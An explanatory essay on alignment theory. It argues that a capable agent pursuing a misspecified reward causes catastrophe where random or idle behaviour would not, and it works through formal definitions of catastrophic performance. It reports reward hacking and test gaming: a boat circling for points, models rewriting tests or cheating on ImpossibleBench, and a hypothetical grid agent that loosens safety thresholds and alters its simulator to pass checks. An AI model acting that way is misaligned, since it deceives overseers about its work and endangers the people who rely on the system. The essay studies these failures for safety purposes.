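# When capability, not incompetence, makes a misspecified objective catastrophic

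## The claim and the terms needed to state it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. One of its oldest problems is that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. They give the system an approximate objective instead, and the system may achieve that objective in ways the designers don't want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) pair that warning with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter as a result.

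The claim is that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts at random or does nothing does little harm, while a very capable agent with a misspecified objective causes a catastrophe. Midas, for example, came to harm because his genie was able to grant his wish, and a genie who failed would have left him about as well off as before.

The agent in this claim does not intend harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares it to people who cut down a rainforest. They do not set out to hurt the animals, and the animals fare better than they would under people who did, but the result is still a catastrophe for the animals. An earlier theorem by the same three researchers, published in March 2026, gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer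 has put a prohibitive amount of information into the objective. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe.

### Designers, agents and two rewards

A designer builds an agent and decides whether to deploy it in an environment. The agent follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation. The outcome is the whole history of what then happens in the environment. For an agent that writes software, the outcome includes the requests that arrive, the data the program reads, and the logs of how the code runs from then on.

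The true reward is a function that scores outcomes by what the designer actually wants. Nobody has written this function down, so the agent gets a proxy reward that only approximates it. If the proxy ranks some outcomes differently from the true reward, the objective is misspecified. Few environments avoid this problem. Van Roy's example of one that does is chess, where a player who cares only about winning can assign 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to the rest. This reward omits nothing the player cares about. The queen, for example, needs no value of its own because it matters only as a means of winning.

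Both of these rewards are consequentialist objectives, meaning they score outcomes, whatever actions produced them. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves. The common example is a system that learns to imitate people, which is rewarded for doing what a person would have done at that point, whether or not things turn out well. The March 2026 theorem covers only consequentialist objectives. This restriction matters because an objective that scores outcomes lets the agent choose the means, and a capable agent may find means the designer never thought of.

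Capability is how well an agent models its environment and can find policies that score highly on its objective. Optimisation pressure is how far selection by the proxy reward moves the agent away from its starting behaviour. The two tend to rise together, but a capable agent can be under little optimisation pressure. For example, developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) while penalising it for drifting from the model they started with. A heavy penalty keeps optimisation pressure low, however capable the model is. The March 2026 paper treats a penalty of this kind as one way of constraining capability, so the two terms are less distinct in its mathematics than in ordinary use.

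### Reward hacking, and why a harmless case settles little

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that points would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

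In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, while a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer meant. If so, getting the objective right matters more as algorithms improve.

Still, the boat is weak evidence about catastrophe. If the true reward is for finishing the race, the circling boat gets the same reward as a boat that never leaves the starting line. Its skill didn't help the designer, but it also didn't make the outcome worse than idleness would have, which is the part of the claim that needs support. The lagoon also contained nothing worth losing, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. A designer can make that kind of repair after a failed game, but it may be too late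 to make it after a catastrophe.

Concluding that reward hacking will stay harmless would be just as hasty. Many of the amusing cases rely on simulator bugs, as when a robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug is incidental and that similar failures could happen in the real world. In their account, the designer made a false assumption about the environment, and the agent exploited it. The designer of a system that optimises real traffic could as easily assume, wrongly, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

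Formal definitions of reward hacking do not specify how bad the outcome is either. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Marklund and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the agent's final policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) added a comparison with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version of their definition in which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward for some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The shortfall can be slight or disastrous under this definition.

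The same gap appears in the experimental testbed of *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a language model works on an arithmetic puzzle and can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the model has solved the puzzle. A hack is a run that scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, for instance because the model rewrote the test to always pass. This definition makes hacks easy to count, but a wrong answer without tampering also earns a true reward of 0, so a hack never scores lower on the true reward than an ordinary failure.

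### A coding agent on an energy grid

The March 2026 paper gives a higher-stakes example, a coding agent that works on an energy grid's software. An idle agent would leave the grid running as before, and one that acted at random might cause minor disruptions. The agent would need considerable competence even to write a change that the software's maintainers would accept, let alone one that does substantial damage.

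Now suppose the agent maximises a proxy reward based on two sensible measures, the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces the outage count by loosening the thresholds. The simulation tests could expose the added risk, so the agent also alters the simulator to keep the code passing. The proxy reward is high, but the grid has lost its protection against a catastrophic blackout.

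This is a thought experiment, but the cheating in it has a counterpart in practice. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Frontier models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

The example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent has access to the thresholds and the simulator, which a cautious operator might deny it. The second is that a skilled agent can get a dangerous change past reviewers who would stop a clumsy one. The random agent is harmless partly because reviewers reject its changes, and the capable agent faces the same review. Getting past review seems plausible for a subtle change, but less so for an edit to a safety threshold that a reviewer can read in one line.

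### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The grid example does not mean that incompetence is always safe. A clumsy robot that knocks over a vase does a little harm, and Marklund and colleagues grant that there could be environments where random actions make things radically worse. An agent that directly controls the grid's circuit breakers, with no reviewer in between, might well be in such an environment.

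Capability is not always dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising solutions. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. The other is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In their view, both solutions show the same ingenuity, but only AlphaGo had the right objective.

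The claim is that the danger requires both capability and a misspecified objective. In the grid example, an agent without the capability could not get a change accepted, while a capable agent with a correctly specified objective would have no reason to loosen a threshold that the operators would want to keep. It would have to reduce outages by fixing their causes. The claim applies only to environments where random behaviour is harmless, so the circuit-breaker case is not a counterexample.

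Saying that catastrophe needs capability is also weaker than saying that capability suffices for it. Suppose a proxy reward misranks two mediocre outcomes but puts the right outcome at the top. An agent that can always reach the top outcome will never act on the error. Whether a capable agent causes a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how much the proxy gets right and for which outcomes.

### Measuring what a proxy reward conveys

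The natural way to fix the proxy in the grid example is to penalise changes to the thresholds and lock the simulator. The March 2026 paper accepts that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The question is then how much information, measured in the units of information theory, the designer has to convey through the proxy reward before the agent starts work.

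A bit is the information in one flip of a fair coin, so ten flips carry ten bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity carries about another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin behind a screen and a friend reports how it landed. The report carries 1 bit about the coin if the friend is always right, and none if the friend answers at random. If the friend is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin fell, the report carries about 0.53 bits, which is the coin's 1 bit of uncertainty minus the 0.47 bits that remain after the report.

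A proxy reward carries information about the true reward, just as the friend's report carries information about the coin. If each of a thousand outcomes is independently good or bad with even odds, a perfect proxy carries 1,000 bits about the true reward, while a proxy that is right about each outcome nine times in ten, with independent errors, carries about 531.

Marklund and colleagues treat the designer's preferences as random and explain this randomness as "specification uncertainty". Given enough time, the designer could in principle write down a full specification of their preferences. Until they do, they don't know which specification they would arrive at, and the probabilities represent this uncertainty.

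KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a coin that lands heads with probability p and a second coin that lands heads with probability q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Base-2 logarithms give D in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If an observer expects the coin to behave like q but it behaves like p, D is the average extra surprise per flip. D is zero when p and q are equal. It is about 0.53 bits when p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, but about 0.74 bits when the two values are swapped, so D is not a distance in the everyday sense.

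The mutual information between the coin and the friend's report was also 0.53 because mutual information is a KL divergence. It compares how the coin and the report actually occur together with how they would occur together if the report were unrelated to the coin. KL divergence can also measure optimisation pressure, with the trained agent's distribution over behaviour as p and its starting distribution as q.

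The divergence's behaviour at very small q matters most for the March 2026 theorem. With p fixed at 0.5, the divergence is about 2.3 bits at q = 0.01, about 4.0 at q = 0.001, and about 9.0 at q = one in a million. It grows slowly but without bound as q approaches zero. The theorem's lower bound on the information in a safe proxy reward contains a term of this form. In that term, p is the level of true reward that the designer insists on, and q is close to the level an agent would achieve by fully maximising a reward function that carries no information about the designer's wishes.

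## How to measure catastrophe rather than mere failure

To apply the theorem, a designer must decide how much true reward to require. If the level is near the best achievable outcome, a merely disappointing agent will count as a catastrophe, and if it is near the worst, almost nothing will. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* treats the line between catastrophic outcomes and the rest as a philosophical question, but applying the theorem requires a number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have proposed two ways to set it, the first in the March 2026 paper and the second in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

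### Why the best and worst cases don't work

Best-case value is the expected true return of an agent that knows both the environment and the true reward and acts accordingly. Reinforcement learning theory usually reports regret, the shortfall from this value, but regret doesn't distinguish an agent that helps from one that does harm. If the best possible agent would earn 100 and the real one earns 50, the regret is 50 whether the return without any agent would have been 20, which makes deployment a good decision, or 80, which makes it a mistake.

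Worst-case value is the expected true return of an equally knowledgeable agent that tries to make the return as low as possible. That agent is malicious, whereas the people who cleared the rainforest were only indifferent to the animals. Measuring losses against the worst case can also make a huge loss look minor. Suppose life without the agent is worth 100, a world stripped of everything people have built is worth 0, and a world designed to torment them is worth −1,000. Losing everything then covers only 100 of the 1,100 points between life without the agent and the worst case. In a July 2026 theorem on the fragility of value, "catastrophe" without a qualifier refers to worst-case performance, so the stripped world would not count as one.

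### Contemporary and primordial value

The March 2026 paper uses two other reference values. The first concerns an agent whose designer has to choose its policy without any information about the environment or the true reward. Contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward that such an uninformed policy π can reach:

V₀ = max over π of E[true reward when the agent follows π].

The second concerns an agent that knows its environment perfectly and fully maximises a reward function r, where r itself is uninformed. A randomly initialised neural network that maps camera images to rewards would be an example. Primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward that this procedure can reach:

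V̄ = max over r of E[true reward when the agent maximises r].

Strictly, both are suprema, since a best policy or function may not exist. Primordial variance, σ̄², is the variance of the true reward the agent obtains in the second case, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation.

V₀ could be much higher than V̄, even though the second agent is far more competent. The gap V₀ − V̄ is the value lost by giving an agent full competence and no guidance. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that sees through cameras and moves its joints. If an untrained network controls the joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If the robot is superintelligent and an untrained network supplies its rewards, it will do everything in its power to produce whatever images the network happens to score highly, and the resulting world may look nothing like the present one.

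The safety threshold, V†, can be any level in the range

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀,

and performance below V† counts as catastrophic.

The half standard deviation comes from the proof, which treats a true reward between 0 and 1 as a coin's probability of landing heads. A negative reward cannot be a probability, so the proof replaces every negative reward with 0, which raises the average. The first version of the paper used this raised average as the floor. A revision replaced it with V̄ + σ̄/2, which is at least as high whenever V̄ is not negative. If X is the original reward, replacing its negative values with 0 gives (X + |X|)/2. The average of |X| is at most √(V̄² + σ̄²), which is at most V̄ + σ̄. The raised average is therefore at most half the sum of V̄ and V̄ + σ̄, which is V̄ + σ̄/2.

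This floor can exclude many cases. If maximising an uninformed reward function leads to a true reward of 1 or −1 with even odds, then V̄ is 0 and σ̄ is 1, so the threshold must be at least 0.5. If V₀ is below 0.5, no admissible threshold exists and the theorem does not apply, even if V₀ is well above V̄. The floor matters less when good and bad outcomes are both rare. If the true reward is 1 once in a thousand times and 0 otherwise, the floor is about 0.017.

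### Why the authors looked for replacements

Researchers often score agents on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Marklund and colleagues considered this scale and rejected it, because a score of 0 could mean roughly the status quo in one environment and ruin in another. In the game Minecraft, an agent that pressed buttons at random would almost certainly change very little, so its performance would be only slightly worse than having no agent. In another environment, random actions might wreck everything.

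This objection applies less to contemporary value than to a purely random policy, because contemporary value uses the best of the uninformed policies. If the agent has a harmless way of doing nothing, contemporary value will reflect that. But some agents have no such option. For a car at motorway speed, any wheel and pedal position that a designer chose blind would end badly, though the designer could have left the human driver in charge.

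Whether primordial value is a valid benchmark depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal is likely to achieve in the environment, which is not obvious. If such an agent happens to do little damage, primordial value would be close to contemporary value, and with a threshold between the two, a trivial loss would count as catastrophic. Using primordial value also risks circularity, because whether a competent agent with an arbitrary goal causes a catastrophe is the question in dispute. It is better to define catastrophe without reference to such an agent and then prove that the agent causes one.

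### Baseline value, orthogonal value and η

The replacement definitions use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the environment's current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Marklund and colleagues add another set of these probabilities for when the designer deploys no agent. A trajectory is a sequence of states. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with the reward t steps after the first multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

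The baseline value, V∅, is the expected true return from the environment's present state if the designer deploys no agent. An agent that performs below V∅ has done harm. A robot that knocks over a vase has also done harm, so the definition of catastrophe must include how severe the harm is.

Even without the agent, the world contains a lot of information about what people want, because they have long worked to improve it and will continue to. Some of this information comes from evolution instead. People want oxygen, which the air contains, because they evolved on this planet. The second reference value, orthogonal value (V⊥), excludes all this information. It is the expected true return of a trajectory that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can compute. In one simple distribution, the environment jumps at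 every step to a state drawn uniformly from all possible states.

This trajectory doesn't have to start from the present state or follow the environment's dynamics, so V⊥, unlike primordial value, doesn't depend on what any agent can do. An agent with little power may be unable to push performance down that far.

For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

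An equivalent form of the condition is V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥), which holds when the agent has destroyed at least a fraction η of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value. Setting η = 0 requires only that the agent did no good, while η = 1 requires that the outcome be no better than a trajectory unrelated to anyone's wishes. The broken vase meets the condition only if η is tiny.

### A worked example on a grid

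Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy environment, a square grid of n × n cells that wraps around at the edges. The state is a position on the grid. One cell, S⁺, is the place to seek and another, S⁻, is the place to avoid. With d for the number of steps between two cells, the true reward at cell s is

r*(s) = exp(−d(S⁺, s)²/2σ²) − exp(−d(S⁻, s)²/2σ²),

which is close to 1 near S⁺, close to −1 near S⁻ and close to 0 far from both, provided the two cells are far apart. The σ here sets how quickly the reward fades with distance and has nothing to do with σ̄.

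Under the designer's uncertainty, S⁺ and S⁻ are independent, and each is equally likely to be any cell. Every cell therefore has an expected reward of 0, and so does every trajectory that is independent of the true reward. Orthogonal value is therefore 0, whichever distribution is simplest.

The present state is better than that, because people have already worked to improve it. To model this, the paper draws a radius from a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p, then picks the starting cell at random from the cells within that radius of S⁺. If the designer deploys no agent, people keep improving the state. At each step it stays where it is with probability q and otherwise moves one cell closer to S⁺.

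With n = 48, σ = 5, γ = 0.9 and p = q = 0.2, baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this is the return from remaining at the starting cell for ever, and the other 3.7 comes from further human improvement. For η = 0.5 the threshold is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9,

so an agent whose expected return is 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

In this model the agent's action alone determines the next state, so deploying the agent also stops the human improvement. An agent that always stays put earns 4.1 and so destroys (7.8 − 4.1)/7.8, or about 47 percent, of the gap. An agent that moves at random does slightly worse on average. Both come close to the threshold for η = 0.5 without wrecking anything, because they prevent progress that would otherwise have happened. For a very patient designer, the idle agent exceeds that threshold. As γ approaches 1, nearly all of the no-agent future is spent at S⁺,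 where the expected reward is about 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.41 at the starting cell, so the idle agent destroys roughly 57 percent of the gap.

A capable agent with an arbitrary goal does worse than the idle one. If it heads for a randomly chosen cell and stays there, it still collects some reward while leaving the neighbourhood of S⁺, and its expected return is between 0 and 4.1.

### Why losing a Minecraft city counts as a catastrophe

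The grid shows how to calculate the values but gives no reason to call the drop from 7.8 to 0 a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues concede that a human designer might not consider any path through the grid catastrophic. They turn to Minecraft because its states are easy to define and its players can build up things that would matter if lost.

This version of the game world is a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each of which holds one of 440 kinds of content, such as rock, wood or air. That allows 440 to the power of a billion configurations. A human player has spent a long time building a city to the designer's taste, and the designer is considering adding an AI player as an assistant. The designer also has a worst possible city in mind. A designer with a phobia of spiders, for instance, might dread a city where every building looks like one.

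Suppose the state at each step is a uniformly random configuration. Almost all configurations are rubble with no buildings or parks, so the city is gone. But a random configuration is also very unlikely to contain spider-shaped buildings, so the result is still far better than the worst case. The definition is meant to pick out this intermediate level of disaster.

The simplest distribution may not be the uniform one, so the argument has to cover every distribution that is at least as simple. It measures simplicity by counting the symbols in a Python program. Leaving out the opening and the word "return", which all the programs share, the program for the uniform distribution is 1/440\*\*10\*\*9, which has 12 symbols (the double asterisk means "to the power of"). A distribution that favoured attractive cities would need a program that describes what makes a city attractive, and 12 symbols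 seem far too few for that. They also seem too few to describe a spider-shaped building. If so, no candidate for the simplest distribution would produce the attractive city or the nightmare.

Part of this informal argument has a proof. Given a program for a distribution, one can describe any state by its rank in order of probability. If the program is short and the state has no short description, the rank must be a very long number, because otherwise the program and the rank together would describe the state briefly. The nth most probable state can't have a probability above 1/n, so a simple distribution gives each complex state only a tiny probability. A companion result covers sets of states, which is necessary because many attractive cities could together be probable even if each one is not.

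The proof contains a constant that depends on the choice of language, and one can construct a language in which the designer's ideal city has the shortest description of all. Orthogonal value could then equal the best possible value. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect every commonly used language to lead to the same conclusion as Python. They also assume Python without add-on packages; a package of ready-made cities could give a fine city a short description. They leave open why states with short descriptions in ordinary languages should be undesirable.

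In small environments, the problem can arise even in an ordinary language such as Python. Suppose the only states are 1 for a power grid that works and 0 for one that has failed. The shortest valid Python program is "s", which returns the state as the probability. It gives the working grid a probability of 1, so orthogonal value is the value of a grid that never fails, and no baseline can exceed it. If the labels are swapped, orthogonal value becomes the value of a grid that never works. The toy environment of 48 × 48 cells avoids this because the designer's uncertainty makes every cell equally good on average, and Minecraft does because it is enormous. An application with neither feature would need a separate argument that its orthogonal value is meaningful.

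### What the definition takes for granted

The definition makes sense only if baseline value exceeds orthogonal value. Suppose the baseline were −2 and orthogonal value 0. An agent that raised performance to −1 would have improved on the baseline but still satisfy the condition for η = 1. Marklund and colleagues expect the gap to be positive in realistic cases and consider the exceptions contrived, such as a world that people have been steadily making worse by their own standards. That is plausible for the world as a whole, but less so for an agent with a narrow job in a place already in a terrible state, such as a contaminated site, if the model of the environment covers only that site.

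Performance in the definition is also an average over chance events, the designer's uncertainty about the environment and the true reward, and the different agents that the design process might produce. Suppose baseline value is 100 and orthogonal value is 0. A design process that yields 200 with 95 percent probability and 0 otherwise has a performance of 190, so it counts as beneficial despite a 5 percent chance of losing everything. Similarly, a guaranteed loss of a tenth of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value counts as exactly as catastrophic as a 10 percent chance of losing the whole gap.

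One defence of the averaging is that the true return represents the designer's preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes, so a designer who would refuse the gamble doesn't value the good result at 200. But this defence requires the designer to have definite probabilities. Stefánsson notes that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on whether numerical probabilities are available, only comparative judgements, or neither.

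The probabilities represent the beliefs of the designer or some third party, not those of the agent. In much of the earlier work, the prior (the probability distribution at the outset) represents the agent's own beliefs. Marklund and colleagues object that the designer builds such a prior into the agent, so it is part of what is being tested. If the test used the agent's prior, an agent with badly mistaken beliefs might pass because it would be judged by those same beliefs.

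Finally, the definition equates catastrophe with the loss of benefits that people have accumulated or could expect, which gives it a clear advantage over a fixed list of terrible events. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, human extinction, partly because humanity will die out eventually anyway. She argues that premature extinction is what matters for decisions. Baseline value accounts for this because it already includes any decline that would have occurred without the agent.

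The equation also has limitations. Because η measures a share, it doesn't reflect the size of what was lost, and an agent that completely ruins a trivial project has the same η as one that completely ruins a civilisation. The scale also stops at η = 1, so it does not distinguish an agent that leaves rubble from one that builds the city of spiders. Finally, η covers only the designer's benefits, so an outcome that suits the designer but devastates everyone else is not a catastrophe by this definition unless the designer cares about them.

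### Fitting the new values to the old theorem

The two sets of terms are easy to mix up, partly because the later paper reuses some of the earlier vocabulary. Marklund and colleagues now call the state of the environment when the agent becomes available the "contemporary state", and in a caption they call Minecraft before any human activity the "primordial state". They also label the toy grid's baseline value, 7.8, with V₀, the old symbol for contemporary value. The grid's contemporary value is about 4.1, because an agent that doesn't know where S⁺ lies can do no better than stay put.

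| | March 2026 paper | Marklund and colleagues, new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper value | Contemporary value V₀, from the best uninformed policy | Baseline value V∅, with no agent deployed |
| Lower value | Primordial value V̄, from maximising the best uninformed reward function | Orthogonal value V⊥, from the simplest trajectory distribution independent of the true reward |
| Catastrophic performance | Below V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀ | At or below ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅ |
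| Upper and lower values in the toy grid | About 4.1 and 4.1 | About 7.8 and 0 |

The two 4.1s in the table illustrate why primordial value was a poor choice. An uninformed reward function could reward the agent if nothing ever changes. The designer needs no information about S⁺ to write it, and an agent that maximises it will stay put. Primordial value is the best that any uninformed reward function can achieve, so in the toy grid it equals contemporary value.

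The revision of the March paper that introduced the σ̄/2 term still uses contemporary and primordial value. Marklund and colleagues attribute the abandoned lower value to "an early version" of that paper, which suggests that they intend to replace it there too. The lower value should be fairly easy to replace. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from a single distribution, and that they carry no information about which outcomes the agent can bring about. Under those assumptions, any trajectory unrelated to the true reward has the same expected reward as any other, so orthogonal value and primordial value coincide. A designer could then set V† equal to ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅ and apply the theorem unchanged, provided V† is at least V̄ + σ̄/2.

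Changing the upper value has a larger effect. The threshold in the March paper can never exceed V₀, which is defined as the value the best uninformed policy achieves, so some uninformed policy is always safe. That guarantee is lost once the threshold depends on baseline value. Whether an agent that acts simply or at random stays close to V∅ then depends on the environment. The idle agent on the toy grid, for example, does not stay close, since it loses nearly half the gap.

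## When random or simple behaviour is harmless

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the source of the March 2026 theorem, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state that simple or random behaviour is safe under their conditions. They assume this half of the claim rather than derive it. They cap the safety threshold at contemporary value, so the best uninformed policy meets it on average by construction. The theorem's lower bound on information doesn't depend on this cap, because its proof needs only a threshold above V̄ + σ̄/2. A reader could therefore accept the bound and still doubt that random behaviour is safe in any environment of interest.

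The cap also applies only to the best uninformed policy. In the cases they have in mind, Marklund and colleagues expect the designer's uncertainty to be symmetric enough that all uninformed policies do about equally well, but this is a further assumption about the environment.

The assumption is easy to see in the simplified case used to explain the theorem. Policies and outcomes are two infinite lists. Each outcome is safe with probability p_safe and each policy is safe with probability p_pol, where p_pol must be larger than p_safe. The nth safe policy leads to the nth safe outcome that the agent can attain. If p_safe is 0.001 and p_pol is 0.99, an uninformed policy is safe 99 times in 100, while an agent that maximises an uninformed reward function reaches a safe outcome once in 1,000 times, a gap that comes entirely from the choice of these two numbers.

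This one-to-one matching works only because the lists are infinite. In a finite world with as many policies as attainable outcomes, if only 0.1 percent of the outcomes were good, 99 percent of the policies could lead to good outcomes only if many of them shared the same ones.

The paper's example of a humanoid robot shows how random behaviour could be harmless. Standing up takes continuous, coordinated movement of the joints, which an untrained network almost never produces. A robot controlled by such a network may twitch on the floor or lie still, but the room looks much the same either way. By contrast, a superintelligent robot that maximises an untrained network's scores for its camera images can carry out plans that almost no random policy would produce, and Marklund and colleagues think the result would probably be catastrophic.

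Both parts of the example depend on details. A heavy robot that collapses at the top of a staircase may kill someone below. The skilled robot might be able to produce the highest-scoring image by holding a printed card in front of its camera, and the damage would then depend on what it did to keep the card there.

### Four behaviours that go by the same name

"Simple or random" can describe several things with very different consequences: an agent that does nothing, one that picks each action at random, one that follows a randomly chosen policy, or a world whose state comes from a simple distribution.

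| | What is simple or random | In Minecraft, with a finished city | At the wheel of a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The agent takes no action | The city stands | A crash at the next bend |
| Random actions | A new draw at every step | Slight damage at most | A crash |
| Random policy | A single draw of a rule, which the agent then follows | Usually slight damage, but more if the rule is a destructive habit | A crash, unless the rule happens to suit the road |
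| Simple distribution over world states | The state of the world itself | Rubble or empty air | No car and no road |

Baseline value refers to deploying no agent, which can lead to a different outcome than deploying an idle one. This happens when the idle agent replaces people who would have kept improving things, as it did on the toy grid.

Random actions tend to cancel out. An agent that takes 10,000 steps on open ground, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 100 steps from where it began. A randomly drawn policy can take the agent much farther. If the designer happens to draw the rule "always walk north", the agent ends up 10,000 steps away.

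How the designer draws a random policy matters. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of events. If the designer drew each action independently, the agent would behave exactly like one that chooses a new random action at every step, because no history ever occurs twice. An untrained neural network, however, tends to respond to similar situations in similar ways, so it may have a consistent habit that nobody has checked for harm.

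A simple distribution over world states has little to do with any agent's behaviour. The uniform distribution reduces the Minecraft city to rubble. Marklund and colleagues also give the example of a distribution that puts all the probability on an orderly but empty world, in which every cell contains air and the city is gone.

A clumsy player could hardly bring about either result. If each action changes at most one of the billion cells, 1,000 actions can lead to at most about 10^11,643 of the game's roughly 10^2,600,000,000 configurations. Each reachable configuration differs from the current one in at most 1,000 cells, so the city survives in nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues can therefore treat a simple distribution over states as catastrophic and still expect an agent that presses buttons at random to do almost no harm.

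### A present state that is good and stays good

Doing nothing preserves value only if something valuable already exists and would last without the agent's help. The coding agent in the March 2026 paper meets both conditions because people already run the energy grid and would keep running it if the agent did nothing.

Doing nothing can be harmful when nobody else is in charge, as simulated power grids show. In Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition held annually between 2019 and 2023, an agent has to keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and rearranging connections. Researchers often compare agents with one that does nothing. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that in a network with five nodes, the do-nothing agent lasted on average only 213 of 2,016 time steps before the grid failed. A trained agent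 and a "greedy" agent both lasted all 2,016. A greedy agent simulates the next time step under each available action and takes the best one, as *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Looking one step ahead was therefore enough to prevent a failure that was almost certain if the agent did nothing.

Results from the competition's 2022 test environment support the same conclusion. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the idle agent survived a median of 229 steps, compared with 1,232 for one of the trained agents. The competition scores inaction at 0 but allows scores as low as −100, because acting badly can be worse than doing nothing.

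Even so, doing nothing is sometimes safe on these grids. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) identifies three test scenarios that an agent can complete without acting. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), an entrant in the 2019 competition introduced a warning flag that keeps the agent inactive until the load on a line passes a set level, and all later solutions used the same mechanism. When a line is close to its limit, inaction can black out the grid.

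These results are consistent with the example of the coding agent, which works alongside human operators. They show that the same inaction can be harmless in an assistant but disastrous in a sole operator. If a company first used the coding agent as an assistant and later dismissed the operators, the agent's inaction would no longer be safe, even though the agent hadn't changed.

### A narrow path to catastrophe

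Random action is safer when catastrophe requires a long and specific sequence of steps. Suppose it takes ten particular actions in a row, and the agent chooses each action at random from 20 options. The probability that one attempt succeeds is

(1/20)¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about one in 10 trillion. An agent that knows the sequence and wants its result succeeds on the first attempt. The difference between the two agents amounts to about 43 bits of information about the environment.

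An agent that acts at random is as unlikely to produce a ten-step cure as a ten-step disaster. This is why the March 2026 paper describes contemporary value as useless but benign.

The number is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Version of the example | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| Ten exact steps in a fixed order | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten different steps in any order | 1 in 2.8 million |
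| Any of 5 options will do at each of the ten steps | 1 in 1 million |
| A shortcut of four exact steps | 1 in 160,000 |

More attempts also raise the danger. At one attempt per second, a single agent would need about 325,000 years on average to complete the ten exact steps, but a million copies working in parallel would need about four months. With the four-step shortcut, a single agent would need about two days. The copies must choose independently, because a million copies of the same fixed policy in the same situation amount to one attempt.

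The calculation's most important assumption is that every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. If wrong actions only waste time and the progress from correct ones is kept, the agent needs an average of 20 tries for each step, or 200 actions in all. Whether an environment resets partial progress towards disaster can therefore matter far more than the length of the path.

Many sequences may also lead to catastrophe. If a billion of the 10 trillion possible sequences did, the chance per attempt would be about one in 10,000. The proportion of random behaviour that ends badly determines the risk, and the length of any one sequence is only a rough guide to that proportion.

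All these figures assume that the agent knows nothing. If training has made the agent take the right step half the time, its chance of completing all ten steps is one in 1,024. The assumption about uninformed policies does not cover such an agent. Partly capable agents can do serious harm by blundering, and *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) quotes a warning that more capable models can do more harm when they dangerously misunderstand a request.

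### Actions with little leverage

Random behaviour would not be safe in the ten-step example if one of the 20 options caused the catastrophe by itself, because a random agent would choose that option within 20 actions on average. Random behaviour is therefore harmless only if single actions have small effects.

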